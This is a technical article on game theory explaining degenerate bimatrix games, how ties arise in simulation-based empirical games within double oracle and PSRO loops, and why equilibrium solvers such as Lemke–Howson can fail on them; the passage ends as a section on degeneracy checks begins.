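# Degenerate empirical games: why a Lemke–Howson solver can fail and a linear complementarity solver succeed

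## The equilibrium step in simulation-based game solving

A Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory, is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For a small two-player game, a computer can find an equilibrium from a table of payoffs. Poker, auctions and the video game StarCraft have far too many strategies for such a table, so researchers simulate a few strategies against each other, solve the small game that results, use the solution to find better strategies, and repeat. The small game sometimes contains ties, where a player has several equally good replies, and certain kinds of tie make some equilibrium-finding programs fail.

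### Payoffs, best responses and regret

A *bimatrix game* is a two-player game whose payoffs are given by two matrices, A and B. The row player has m strategies, the column player has n, and they choose simultaneously. If they choose row i and column j, the row player receives the entry of A in that position and the column player receives the corresponding entry of B. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) use the example "Bach or Stravinsky" in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

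| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A *pure strategy* is a single row or column. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, written x for the row player and y for the column player. Its *support* is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. The row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, the average of the entries of A weighted by each cell's probability. If both players choose by tossing a fair coin, each cell has probability 1/4 and each player's expected payoff is (3 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1.25.

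A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most possible against the other player's fixed strategy. Against a coin-tossing column player, Bach earns the row player 1.5 and Stravinsky earns 1, so Bach is the best response. *Regret* is the most a player could gain by changing strategy while the other player's stays fixed. When both players toss coins, the row player earns 1.25, so the row player's regret is 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25. By symmetry, the column player's regret is the same. In a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to the other, so both regrets are zero. "Both Bach" and "both Stravinsky" are Nash equilibria.

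There is a third equilibrium, in which both people randomise. The way to find it is the *best-response condition*: a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy in its support is one. Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, gives a one-line proof. Write (Ay)ᵢ for the payoff of row i against y, and u for the largest of these payoffs. Then

xᵀAy = u − Σᵢ xᵢ(u − (Ay)ᵢ).

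No term in the sum is negative, so a mixture never earns more than u. It earns exactly u only if it puts no probability on a row that earns less than u. With this condition, we can check whether x is a best response by comparing only m numbers, instead of comparing x with infinitely many other mixed strategies as the definition requires.

In the concert game, the row player can randomise in equilibrium only if both rows give the same expected payoff. If the column player chooses Bach with probability q, those payoffs are 3q and 2(1 − q), which are equal at q = 2/5. By the same reasoning, the row player chooses Bach with probability 3/5, and each player expects 1.2. (Wellman and his co-authors place this equilibrium at 2/3 and 1/3, which would fit payoffs of 2 and 1, not the 3 and 2 in their table.) Each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs because they must keep the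 other player indifferent.

Against q = 2/5, every mixture of the two rows earns 1.2, so the row player has infinitely many best responses. This happens in any equilibrium in which a player randomises, and it does not make a game degenerate. A game is *degenerate* if some mixed strategy has more pure best responses than strategies in its support. The column player's mixture has two pure best responses and two strategies in its support.

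### Games estimated by simulation

When A and B cannot be written down directly, *empirical game-theoretic analysis* estimates the payoffs with a simulator. The analyst picks a few strategies, runs the simulator on every combination of them, and enters the average payoff of each combination in a matrix. The result is the *empirical game*, which approximates a larger game called the *full game*. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) gives an example in which ten simulations of one pair of strategies give the first player payoffs of 99, 95, 100, 96, 95, 100, 92, 95, 93 and 94, and the matrix entry is the mean, 95.9.

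In an auction example from a survey by Wellman and colleagues, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another. Each bidder bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of their winnings. There are 27 strategy combinations, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. Wellman and colleagues simulated each of the ten 10,000 times. When everyone uses 0.3, each bidder earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who alone switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. Everyone using 0.3 is therefore an equilibrium, and it is the only pure one.

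Noise in the averages is the first of two ways an empirical game can mislead. In a related auction game, Wellman and colleagues drew 100 random instances and looked for approximate pure equilibria after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 samples per combination. They found many spurious equilibria at 100 samples, but these steadily disappeared as the samples accumulated. If every estimate is within ε of the true payoff, a player at an exact equilibrium of the empirical game can gain at most 2ε by switching to another strategy in that game, because the estimate for the current strategy may be up to ε too high and the estimate for the alternative up to ε too low.

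The second problem is that the empirical game leaves out almost all the strategies of the full game, and taking more samples does not fix this. A profile with zero regret among three bidding fractions can have a large regret once players may bid in any way. So the analyst has to search for missing strategies.

### The double oracle loop

The *double oracle* algorithm is a systematic way to do that search. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced it for a robot that must cross a building while an opponent hides sensors in it. The robot's strategies are routes, and the opponent's are sensor placements. Two sensors and 100 possible locations give 4,950 placements, and there are far more routes. But once one player's mixed strategy is fixed, finding the other player's best reply is an ordinary planning problem, for which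 fast methods exist. A routine that finds such a reply is called an *oracle*, and the algorithm uses one for each player.

In the setting of simulated payoffs, the loop runs as follows.

1. Give each player one strategy and simulate the pair. The empirical game has a single cell.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game.
3. For each player, compute a best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy, searching the *full* game.
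4. If neither player gains by switching to that best response, stop. In practice researchers stop when the gain falls below a threshold or the time runs out.
5. Otherwise add the best responses to the empirical game, simulate the new combinations, and go back to step 2. When both players add a strategy to a k×k game, there are 2k + 1 new cells to fill.

Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, is a quick test of the loop. Both players start with only rock, so the only equilibrium is rock against rock. The best response is paper, which both players add. In the game of rock and paper, paper always does at least as well as rock, and the equilibrium is paper against paper. The best response is now scissors, which both players add. With all three strategies present, the equilibrium gives each a probability of 1/3, neither player can gain by switching, and the loop stops. This is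 the worst case, since the empirical game has grown to the size of the full game.

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, explain why the loop must end when the full game is finite and the payoffs are exact. If both best responses are already in the empirical game, neither can improve on an equilibrium of that game, and the stopping test succeeds. So every round that does not end the loop adds at least one new strategy, and the full game has only finitely many. This argument requires step 2 to produce a true equilibrium.

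The guarantee that the loop converges does not ensure that it converges quickly. Zhang and Sandholm construct a game in which two players each name a number and the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. The best reply to any number is the next one up, so the loop advances by only one number per round, and a game with a compact description can allow exponentially many numbers. If every win is worth one point instead, all larger numbers are equally good replies, and progress is this slow only when the oracle keeps choosing the smallest of them. In a third construction, the delay depends on which equilibrium the solver returns when the empirical game has several. These are worst cases, and in practice tens or hundreds of rounds often suffice even for enormous games. Still, they show that the choice among equally correct answers can affect how many rounds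 the loop needs.

Regret can rise from one round to the next even when the solver is working correctly. Wellman and colleagues reproduce a four-strategy game in which adding the strategies in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 yields full-game regrets of 3, 4, 5 and 0. Double oracle would do better here because strategy 4 is the best response to strategy 1 and would be added in the first round.

### Policy-space response oracles and the meta-strategy solver

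*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, is now the common version of this loop. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced the exact oracle with reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error. Each strategy is a *policy*, a rule that maps a player's observations to actions, usually represented by a neural network. To train a new policy, the program repeatedly draws an opponent at random from the other player's current mixed strategy, plays an episode against it, and updates the network. This training gives only an approximate best response. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that the regret researchers measure with it is therefore a lower bound on the true regret, because training may have missed a better reply.

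Lanctot and colleagues also generalised step 2. In PSRO, a *meta-strategy solver* takes the empirical game as input and returns one probability distribution for each player over the policies found so far. The simulator fills in the game's payoff matrix, and the solver's distributions determine the opponents for the next round of training. If the solver returns a Nash equilibrium, PSRO with two players is double oracle. A solver that returns equal probabilities for all policies makes PSRO equivalent to fictitious play, a classical method in which each player responds to the average of the other's past behaviour.

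Lanctot and colleagues argued that policies trained against an equilibrium can fit it too closely and do badly elsewhere, and they tried solvers that give every policy some minimum probability. But Bighashdel and colleagues report that Nash equilibrium remains the most common choice. According to *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), standard PSRO uses the same solver to set the training opponents and to produce the profile whose exploitability researchers measure. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is the sum of the players' regrets. A fault in the solver can therefore spoil both the training and the measurement.

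Whatever the target, the solver must return a valid profile, meaning nonnegative probabilities that sum to one for each player. Without that, the training step has no distribution from which to draw opponents. The solver must also succeed every time, because it runs unattended. Konicki and colleagues averaged their regret curves over 25 runs from random starting strategies, and each run called the solver once per round on a matrix that no one had inspected. If a solver succeeds on 99 percent of such matrices and its failures are independent, it has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in a run of 100 rounds.

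If a solver returns valid probabilities that are not an equilibrium, the error can be harder to notice than a crash, especially when the program stops as soon as the oracles produce nothing new. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors hold rock and paper, and the solver wrongly returns rock against rock. The best response is paper, which both players already have, so the program adds nothing and stops. It then reports rock against rock as its solution, even though either player could win every time by switching to paper.

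For zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, linear programming can carry out the equilibrium step in polynomial time. For general bimatrix games, a standard choice is the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964, which moves from one candidate solution to the next by rewriting a system of linear equations. Some implementations fail on some of the matrices that a PSRO run produces, and Konicki and colleagues saw experiments halt on degenerate games, which have ties.

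## What makes a game degenerate

A game is degenerate if some strategy, pure or mixed, has more pure best responses than pure strategies in its support, and *nondegenerate* otherwise. A pure strategy has a support of one, so a game is degenerate if any single row or column has two best responses. A mixture of two columns can have two best responses without making the game degenerate, but a third would make it so.

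A player can have infinitely many best responses in a nondegenerate game, such as the concert game, though people sometimes describe degenerate games as those with this property. In any game, when two pure strategies are both best responses, every mixture of them earns the same payoff and is therefore also a best response.

Matching pennies is simple enough to check for every mixed strategy. Each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

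| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If the column player shows heads with probability h, heads earns the row player 2h − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2h. At h = 1/2 both earn 0, so every strategy of the row player, pure or mixed, is a best response. The definition allows this because (1/2, 1/2) has two strategies in its support and only two pure best responses. At any other h, the row player has only one best response. The same holds with the players exchanged, so the game is nondegenerate. Infinitely many best responses guarantee degeneracy only when they are replies to a pure strategy, because its support has size one and a second pure best response already exceeds that.

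### Two games that differ in one payoff

Game 1 is an example from von Stengel's *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic and Extensive Form* (2011). Its rows are numbered 1 to 3 and its columns 4 and 5, so no two pure strategies share a number.

| Game 1 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 2 | 5, 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 3 | 6, 1 |

Let q be the probability of column 4. Row 1 earns 3, row 2 earns 5 − 3q and row 3 earns 6 − 6q. Row 3 is best when q is below 1/3, row 2 when q is between 1/3 and 2/3, and row 1 when q is above 2/3. Two rows tie for best at each threshold, but the column player mixes two columns there, so these ties don't make the game degenerate.

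If the row player uses probabilities (x₁, x₂, x₃), column 4 earns 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and column 5 earns 2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃. Column 4 is ahead by

x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃.

This is zero only if the row player mixes row 2 with at least one other row. So whenever the column player has two best responses, the row player's strategy has a support of at least two, and Game 1 is nondegenerate.

Game 1 has exactly three equilibria, which we can find by checking the possible values of q. Away from the thresholds, a single row is best and each row has a single best reply, so q can only be 0 or 1 in equilibrium. At q = 1 the best row is row 1, whose best reply is column 4, which gives a pure equilibrium. At q = 0 the best row is row 3, whose best reply is also column 4, so there is no equilibrium. At q = 2/3 the row player may mix rows 1 and 2, and the column player is indifferent if x₁ = 4x₂, which gives (4/5, 1/5,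 0). At q = 1/3 the row player may mix rows 2 and 3, and indifference requires 4x₂ = 2x₃, which gives (0, 1/3, 2/3).

Game 2 comes from *Enumeration of Nash equilibria for two-player games* (Avis, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2010). It differs from Game 1 only in the column player's payoff from column 5 against row 1, which is 3 instead of 2. Row 1 has a support of one but now has two best responses, columns 4 and 5, so the game is degenerate. Column 4's payoff lead over column 5 becomes −4x₂ + 2x₃, which no longer contains x₁.

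When q is above 2/3, row 1 is still the only best response, but the column player is now indifferent between the columns against it, so every such q gives an equilibrium. At q = 2/3 the row player could mix rows 1 and 2, but any weight on row 2 would make column 5 strictly better for the column player, so in equilibrium the row player plays only row 1. The equilibrium at q = 1/3 does not use row 1 and is unchanged.

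| Probability of column 4 | Row strategy in Game 1 | Row strategy in Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | row 1 | row 1 |
| 2/3 < q < 1 | no equilibrium | row 1 |
| q = 2/3 | (4/5, 1/5, 0) | row 1 |
| q = 1/3 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) |

Game 2 therefore has one isolated equilibrium and a segment of equilibria in which the row player plays row 1 and the column player plays any mixture (q, 1 − q) with q from 2/3 to 1.

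Let column 5 earn 3 − δ against row 1, so that δ = 1 gives Game 1 and δ = 0 gives Game 2. For any positive δ there are three equilibria, and the one at q = 2/3 has row probabilities 4/(4 + δ), δ/(4 + δ) and 0. With δ = 0.01, the row player chooses row 1 with probability 0.9975. As δ shrinks to zero, this equilibrium approaches one end of the segment, while the pure equilibrium is at the other end. If δ is even slightly negative, column 5 is the only best reply to row 1, the segment disappears, and the isolated pair is the only equilibrium. Von Stengel makes the same observation about a nearly identical game in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (2002). An error of 0.01 in one estimated payoff can therefore determine whether an empirical game has three equilibria or one.

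### Labels, polytopes and equations

Algorithms work with labels, vertices of a polyhedron, or a system of equations rather than counting best responses directly, and each of these representations has its own version of nondegeneracy. Von Stengel lists five nondegeneracy conditions and shows that they are equivalent.

A *label* is the number of a pure strategy. Each player's mixed strategy, x for the row player and y for the column player, has the labels of that player's unplayed pure strategies and of the opponent's pure best responses to it. By the best-response condition, (x, y) is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy is either unplayed or a best response. Therefore, even in degenerate games, (x, y) is an equilibrium exactly when every label from 1 to m + n appears on x or y.

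Counting labels gives the same test for degeneracy as counting best responses. If x has k rows in its support and b pure best responses, it has m − k labels for the unplayed rows and b for the best responses. The total, m − k + b, exceeds m exactly when b exceeds k. So a game is nondegenerate exactly when no row strategy has more than m labels and no column strategy has more than n. In matching pennies, m = 2 and (1/2, 1/2) has two labels. In Game 2, m = 3 but row 1 has four labels. It has labels 2 and 3 because those rows are unplayed, and 4 and 5 because both columns are best responses.

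The geometric version needs all payoffs to be positive, which adding a constant to each matrix achieves without changing any best response. (Some zeros are harmless, as in Game 1.) Divide each strategy x by v, the most that the column player can earn against it. The rescaled strategies, together with the points between them and the origin, form the body

P = {x : x ≥ 0, Bᵀx ≤ 1}.

P is a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat sides. In Game 1 it is the part of three-dimensional space in which no coordinate is negative and

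3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1  (label 4)
2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1  (label 5).

A point carries label 4 or 5 when the corresponding inequality holds with equality, and label 1, 2 or 3 when the corresponding coordinate is zero. A second polytope, Q = {y : Ay ≤ 1, y ≥ 0}, represents the column player's strategies in the same way. *Equilibrium Computation for Two-Player Games in Strategic Form III* (Oyama, 2016) works through both polytopes for Games 1 and 2. In Game 1, P has five corners apart from the origin. The table converts each corner back into probabilities and shows whether a column strategy carries the missing labels.

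| Corner of P | Row strategy | Its labels | Missing labels | Column strategy with the missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 | (1, 0) |
| (2/7, 1/14, 0) | (4/5, 1/5, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | (2/3, 1/3) |
| (0, 1/6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 | none |
| (0, 1/8, 1/4) | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | (1/3, 2/3) |
| (0, 0, 1/3) | (0, 0, 1) | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 | none |

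The three matches are the three equilibria. In Game 2 the label-5 inequality becomes 3x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, and the two corners at the top of the table merge into one, (1/3, 0, 0), which has labels 2, 3, 4 and 5. Only label 1 is missing, and every column strategy with q of at least 2/3 has it, which gives the same segment of equilibria as before.

A corner of a three-dimensional body normally lies on three of its flat sides, as in a cube. A polytope is *simple* if no point lies on more sides than the polytope has dimensions. The merged corner in Game 2 lies on four sides, so P is not simple. But a game can also be degenerate when both polytopes are simple. If rows 2 and 3 have identical payoffs for the row player, for example, their inequalities in Q coincide. One side then has two labels, so a point can have too many labels without lying on too many sides. More generally, this happens when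 an inequality holds with equality somewhere but is redundant, meaning that removing it would not change the polytope. Von Stengel therefore adds a second requirement to simplicity: if some other mixed strategy equals or weakly dominates a pure strategy (never earns less than it), the pure strategy must also be *strictly* dominated, meaning that some mixed strategy always earns more. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so its inequality never holds with equality and adds no label.

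The version that matters most for a computer program concerns equations. Add a variable to each inequality to take up the slack. For P in Game 1 this gives

3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + s₄ = 1
2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ + s₅ = 1,

with all five variables nonnegative. A label is now simply a variable that equals zero: x₂ = 0 is label 2, and s₅ = 0 is label 5. To find a corner, set three of the variables to zero and solve the two equations for the other two, which are the *basic variables*. With x₂ = x₃ = s₄ = 0, the solution in Game 1 is x₁ = 1/3 and s₅ = 1/3. In Game 2 the second equation starts with 3x₁, and the solution is x₁ = 1/3 and s₅ = 0. A game is nondegenerate exactly when this never happens, so that every basic variable at every corner of P and Q is positive.

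If a basic variable is zero at a corner of P, the corner has at least m + 1 labels, because the m variables that the program set to zero already give it m. Conversely, suppose some point of P has more than m labels. Then fewer than n of its m + n variables are positive. If the point is not a corner, we can move it in a straight line that keeps its zero variables at zero until another variable reaches zero, which must happen because P is bounded. Repeating this leads to a corner where fewer than n variables are positive. A corner has n basic variables, so at least one of them is zero. The same argument works for Q.

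The other two conditions on von Stengel's list are older. Lemke and Howson required in 1964 that the equations for any point's labels be linearly independent, so that none follows from the others. Shapley's 1974 condition is, in effect, that each additional label reduces the dimension of the set of strategies carrying those labels by exactly one. Ickstadt, Theobald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* that some of these equivalences are not easy to prove, and that deciding whether a given game is nondegenerate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every game. The number of corners is finite, unlike the number of mixed strategies in the original definition, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

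### Why a nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria

In an equilibrium (x, y), x and y together have all m + n labels. In a nondegenerate game, x has at most m labels and y at most n, so x has exactly m, y has exactly n, and they share none. A point of P with m labels must be a corner. Otherwise it would lie on a segment of points with those m labels, and at the end of the segment another inequality would hold with equality, giving that endpoint more than m labels. Every equilibrium is therefore a pair of corners, and there are only finitely many such pairs.

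Both players therefore also have supports of the same size. The row strategy x carries the labels of its best responses, y carries the labels of its unplayed columns, and each column label appears exactly once, so the column player uses all the best responses to x and nothing else. If x has k rows in its support, it has exactly k best responses, and y has k columns in its support. An equilibrium with supports of different sizes therefore proves that a game is degenerate. In Game 2, for example, the row player uses one row and the column player mixes two columns at most of the equilibria in the segment.

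We can prove that the number of equilibria is odd with a counting argument that is also the basis of the Lemke–Howson algorithm. We first add the *artificial equilibrium*, in which x and y are both zero vectors, to the possible pairs. It is not a pair of strategies, but it has every label because neither player plays anything. We then choose one label, say 2, and consider all pairs of corners that have every label except possibly 2. From each pair, we can drop a label and move along an edge of P or Q to the next corner.

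- If the pair has all its labels, only label 2 may be dropped, and it appears on one side only. There is one way to leave.
- If label 2 is missing, exactly one other label appears on both sides. It may be dropped from x or from y, so there are two ways to leave.

Such links can only form closed loops and paths with two ends. Each end is a pair with all its labels, so the number of these pairs is even. One of them is the artificial equilibrium, so the number of actual equilibria is odd, which proves that at least one exists. In Game 1, one path joins the artificial equilibrium to the equilibrium at q = 1/3, and another joins the remaining two. In Game 2, the second path has collapsed into the segment.

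The number of equilibria can be odd and still be large. Von Stengel mentions the n×n game in which both players earn 1 if they choose the same number and 0 otherwise. For every nonempty set of numbers, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose uniformly from that set, so the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, or 1,023 for n = 10.

The argument fails in a degenerate game because moving along an edge can lead to a corner with two new labels. There may then be more than two ways to leave that corner, so the links need not form simple paths.

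### Equilibria in convex pieces

A degenerate game can have infinitely many equilibria, but they have a simple structure. For any set K of labels, the row strategies that carry at least those labels form a *convex* set, meaning that every mixture of two strategies in the set is also in the set. This is because each label imposes linear conditions, requiring either that a certain probability is zero or that a certain column has at least as high a payoff as every other column, and any mixture of two strategies that satisfy these conditions also satisfies them. The column strategies that carry at least the labels in a set L form a convex set for the same reason. If K and L together contain every label, each of these row strategies forms an equilibrium with each of these column strategies.

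Every equilibrium arises in this way, since one can take K and L to be the labels it has. There are finitely many choices of K and L, so the set of equilibria is a union of finitely many convex pieces. The pieces not contained in a larger piece are called *maximal Nash subsets*. *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018) traces the idea to Nash, who wrote of "sub-solutions" in 1951. In a nondegenerate game, each maximal Nash subset is a single point.

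An *extreme equilibrium* is a corner of such a piece, an equilibrium that is not a mixture of others in the same piece. Game 2 has three: row 1 against (1, 0), row 1 against (2/3, 1/3), and the isolated pair. A finite list of extreme equilibria, with a note of which ones may be combined, completely describes an infinite set of equilibria. *Game Theory Explorer* (Savani and von Stengel, 2014) presents a program that prints such a list. In its example, the row player first chooses T or B, and the column player sees the choice before moving. Each column is a complete plan, with the reply to T as its first letter and the reply to B as its second.

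| | la | lb | ra | rb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **B** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the row player chooses T, the reply planned for B has no effect, so la and lb tie. T earns 5 and B would earn 4 plus twice the probability of la, so T remains a best response as long as that probability is at most 1/2. This gives a segment of equilibria from pure lb to an equal mixture of la and lb. Similarly, B is in equilibrium with any mixture of lb and rb in which rb has a probability of at least 1/2, which gives a second segment. The program prints the two endpoints of each segment and reports the segments as separate components. The row and column players' payoffs are 5 and 2 throughout the first component and 4 and 4 throughout the second.

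Pieces can also touch, and then their union need not be convex. Von Stengel gives this 2×2 game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

Top is a best response to everything, and the column player is indifferent against it, so Top with any column strategy is an equilibrium. Similarly, Right with any row strategy is an equilibrium. These two segments of equilibria form an L with its corner at (Top, Right). Both (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) are equilibria, but if each player mixes equally between their two strategies, Top earns 1.5 against the column player's mixture and Bottom earns only 1. Averaging two equilibria found by a solver can therefore give a strategy profile that is not an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the average is always an equilibrium. Each player's equilibrium strategies are the solutions of a linear program, and any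 equilibrium strategy of one player can be paired with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so the set of equilibria is convex.

Infinitely many equilibria always mean that a game is degenerate, but the converse is false. Consider a game in which the harmful tie involves a row that no sensible player would use:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

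Top always earns more than Bottom, and Left is the only best response to Top, so (Top, Left) is the only equilibrium. The game is still degenerate, because Left and Right are both best responses to Bottom. If the row player instead gets 2 at (Top, Left) and 1 everywhere else, and the column player's payoffs stay as in the table, the game has exactly two equilibria, (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right). An even number is possible because the counting argument does not apply to degenerate games.

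A game with a single equilibrium can still cause problems for a solver. The Lemke–Howson algorithm starts by choosing a pure strategy and finding the other player's best response to it. If it starts with Bottom in the game above, there are two best responses, and it must choose between them at the first step.

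## Where ties in empirical games come from and how to detect them

Ties like these would almost never occur if each payoff were drawn independently from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution around some approximate value. Von Stengel calls such a game *generic*, and a generic game is nondegenerate with probability one. Two rows tie against a single column only if one draw exactly equals another, which has probability zero. Three rows tie against a mixture of two columns only if the third row earns the same as the first two at the value of q where those two are equal. With the other payoffs fixed, exactly one value of the last payoff achieves this, so this tie also has probability zero. A game has finitely many possible ties of this kind, so the probability that any of them occurs is zero.

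The argument requires payoffs to be both continuous and independent. In empirical games they often are not.

### How ties arise

The oracle can return a strategy that the player already has, because the loop continues as long as the other player receives a new one. In the pseudocode of *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), each player's strategies form a set, so adding an old strategy changes nothing. A program that appends strategies to a list stores two copies. A typical program, such as the one in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), simulates only the combinations that have no payoff yet. If it detects the duplicate, it reuses the stored averages and the two rows are identical. Otherwise, it simulates the copy afresh, and any randomness in the simulations makes the rows slightly different.

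A strategy can be redundant without being a copy of another. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs double oracle on rock-paper-scissors with room for four strategies. After rock, paper and scissors, the oracle returns the equal mixture of the three, which is a correct best response, and the program adds it as a fourth pure strategy. All four strategies earn 0 against the mixture, so they are all best responses to it, which makes the game degenerate.

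Ties also arise when two strategies differ only in situations that never occur. In the game tree from Savani and von Stengel, the plans la and lb tie against T because they differ only in the reply to B. Whether such a tie survives depends on how the analyst estimates payoffs. Konicki and colleagues compare the usual method, which averages separate simulations for each combination of strategies, with a method that estimates the payoff at each endpoint of a game tree and reuses it for every combination that reaches that endpoint. Under the second method, two strategies that lead to the same endpoints with the same probabilities get exactly the same estimate. Two strategies can also get the same estimate when the situation in which they differ is merely rare, because the simulations may never reach it. A situation with a probability of 1/100 has about an 82 percent chance of never occurring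 in 20 simulations.

Games that end in a win, a draw or a loss have few possible payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, a five-move extension of rock-paper-scissors, each move beats two others and loses to two. Every pure strategy therefore has two best responses, according to *Normal form games with N players*, a manual page for the open-source mathematics system SageMath.

Du (2009), in *On the Complexity of Deciding Degeneracy in Games*, considers games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Such a game is nondegenerate exactly when each column of A and each row of B contains a single 1. (Du's theorem allows "at most" one, but if a column of A contains only zeros, all the rows tie against it.) In some of these games, each pairing of strategies always has the same winner, who gets 1 while the loser gets 0. If such a game is nondegenerate and both players have at least two strategies, the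 row player wins exactly n of the mn pairings, one per column, and the column player wins exactly m, one per row. Then mn = m + n, or (m − 1)(n − 1) = 1, which is possible only if m = n = 2, so every larger game of this kind is degenerate.

Averaging over repeated random games makes ties less common, but slowly. Suppose two strategies each have a true win rate of 1/2 against some opponent, and each plays 100 independent games. They tie if the first strategy's wins and the second strategy's losses add up to 100, which is the same as getting exactly 100 heads in 200 tosses of a fair coin. The probability is

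C(200, 100)/2²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.056,

where C(200, 100) is the number of ways to choose 100 tosses out of 200. With N games each, the probability is close to 1/√(πN), so it is about 0.18 for 10 games and 0.018 for 1,000. Dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many games. If the true win rates are 0.5 and 0.6, the probability of a tie after 100 games each is still about 0.02.

Coarse or rounded payoffs can also create ties. In one test game used by Konicki and colleagues, the first player chooses one of ten actions, and the second player sees one of two signals and chooses one of ten replies. The final payoffs come from the 21 multiples of 0.25 from 0 to 5. If the draws are uniform, two or more of the ten replies share the highest payoff with probability 0.22 for any given action and signal. There are 20 combinations of action and signal, and a shared maximum in any of them gives the second player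 at least two best responses to a pure strategy, so more than 99 percent of these full games are degenerate. If payoff estimates are rounded to a step equal to the standard deviation of the noise in each estimate, two equally good strategies tie with probability of about 0.27.

### Which ties matter

Equal numbers in a payoff matrix often don't make the game degenerate. Game 1 contains the number 3 four times and is nondegenerate. A player compares replies to the same opponent strategy, so ties matter only within a column of A for the row player or a row of B for the column player, and only when the tied entries are the highest in that column or row. If two strategies each win 50 of 100 games against an opponent and a third wins 70, the tie between the first two creates no extra best response to that opponent.

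Ties for first place are common when many strategies are about equally good. If ten strategies all have a true win rate of 1/2 against an opponent and each plays 100 games, two or more share the top score with probability 0.14. With ten such opponents, the probability of a tie for the top score against at least one is about 0.79.

### When noise separates equal strategies

Continuous noise removes exact ties. If the simulator adds independent normal noise to every payoff and the program simulates every cell separately, even strategies with equal true payoffs will only nearly tie. The direction of the error can then determine which equilibrium the solver finds.

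A 3×2 game in the SageMath manual shows how large the change can be:

| Average-row game | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 2 | 3, 6 |
| **Row 3** | 1.5, 3 | 1.5, 1 |

For the row player, row 3 is the average of rows 1 and 2. When the column player mixes equally between two columns, all three rows earn 1.5. The game is degenerate because a mixture of two columns has three best responses. The column player is indifferent when x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ = 0. Both (4/5, 1/5, 0) and (0, 1/3, 2/3) satisfy this equation, so each forms an equilibrium with the equal mixture, as does any mixture of the two.

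Suppose the estimates for row 3 are both off by a small amount δ. If δ is negative, row 3 is never a best response, and the only mixed equilibrium has the row strategy (4/5, 1/5, 0). If δ is positive, row 3 is best when q is close to 1/2. The row player could then mix row 3 with either row 1 or row 2, but only the mix with row 2 can make the column player indifferent, and the row strategy is (0, 1/3, 2/3). The sign of a tiny error determines whether the row player uses row 1 four times in five or never. Either strategy has almost no regret in the exact game, but the opponents for the next round of training are very different.

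Konicki and colleagues used normally distributed noise, yet they report that degenerate games halted some of their runs. Independent noise in every cell should have ruled out exact ties. The program may have reused payoffs for repeated strategies or shared endpoints, or near-ties may have caused problems in floating-point arithmetic.

### Checks for degeneracy

Three inexpensive checks catch many degenerate games. With floating-point payoffs, each needs a tolerance for what counts as equal.

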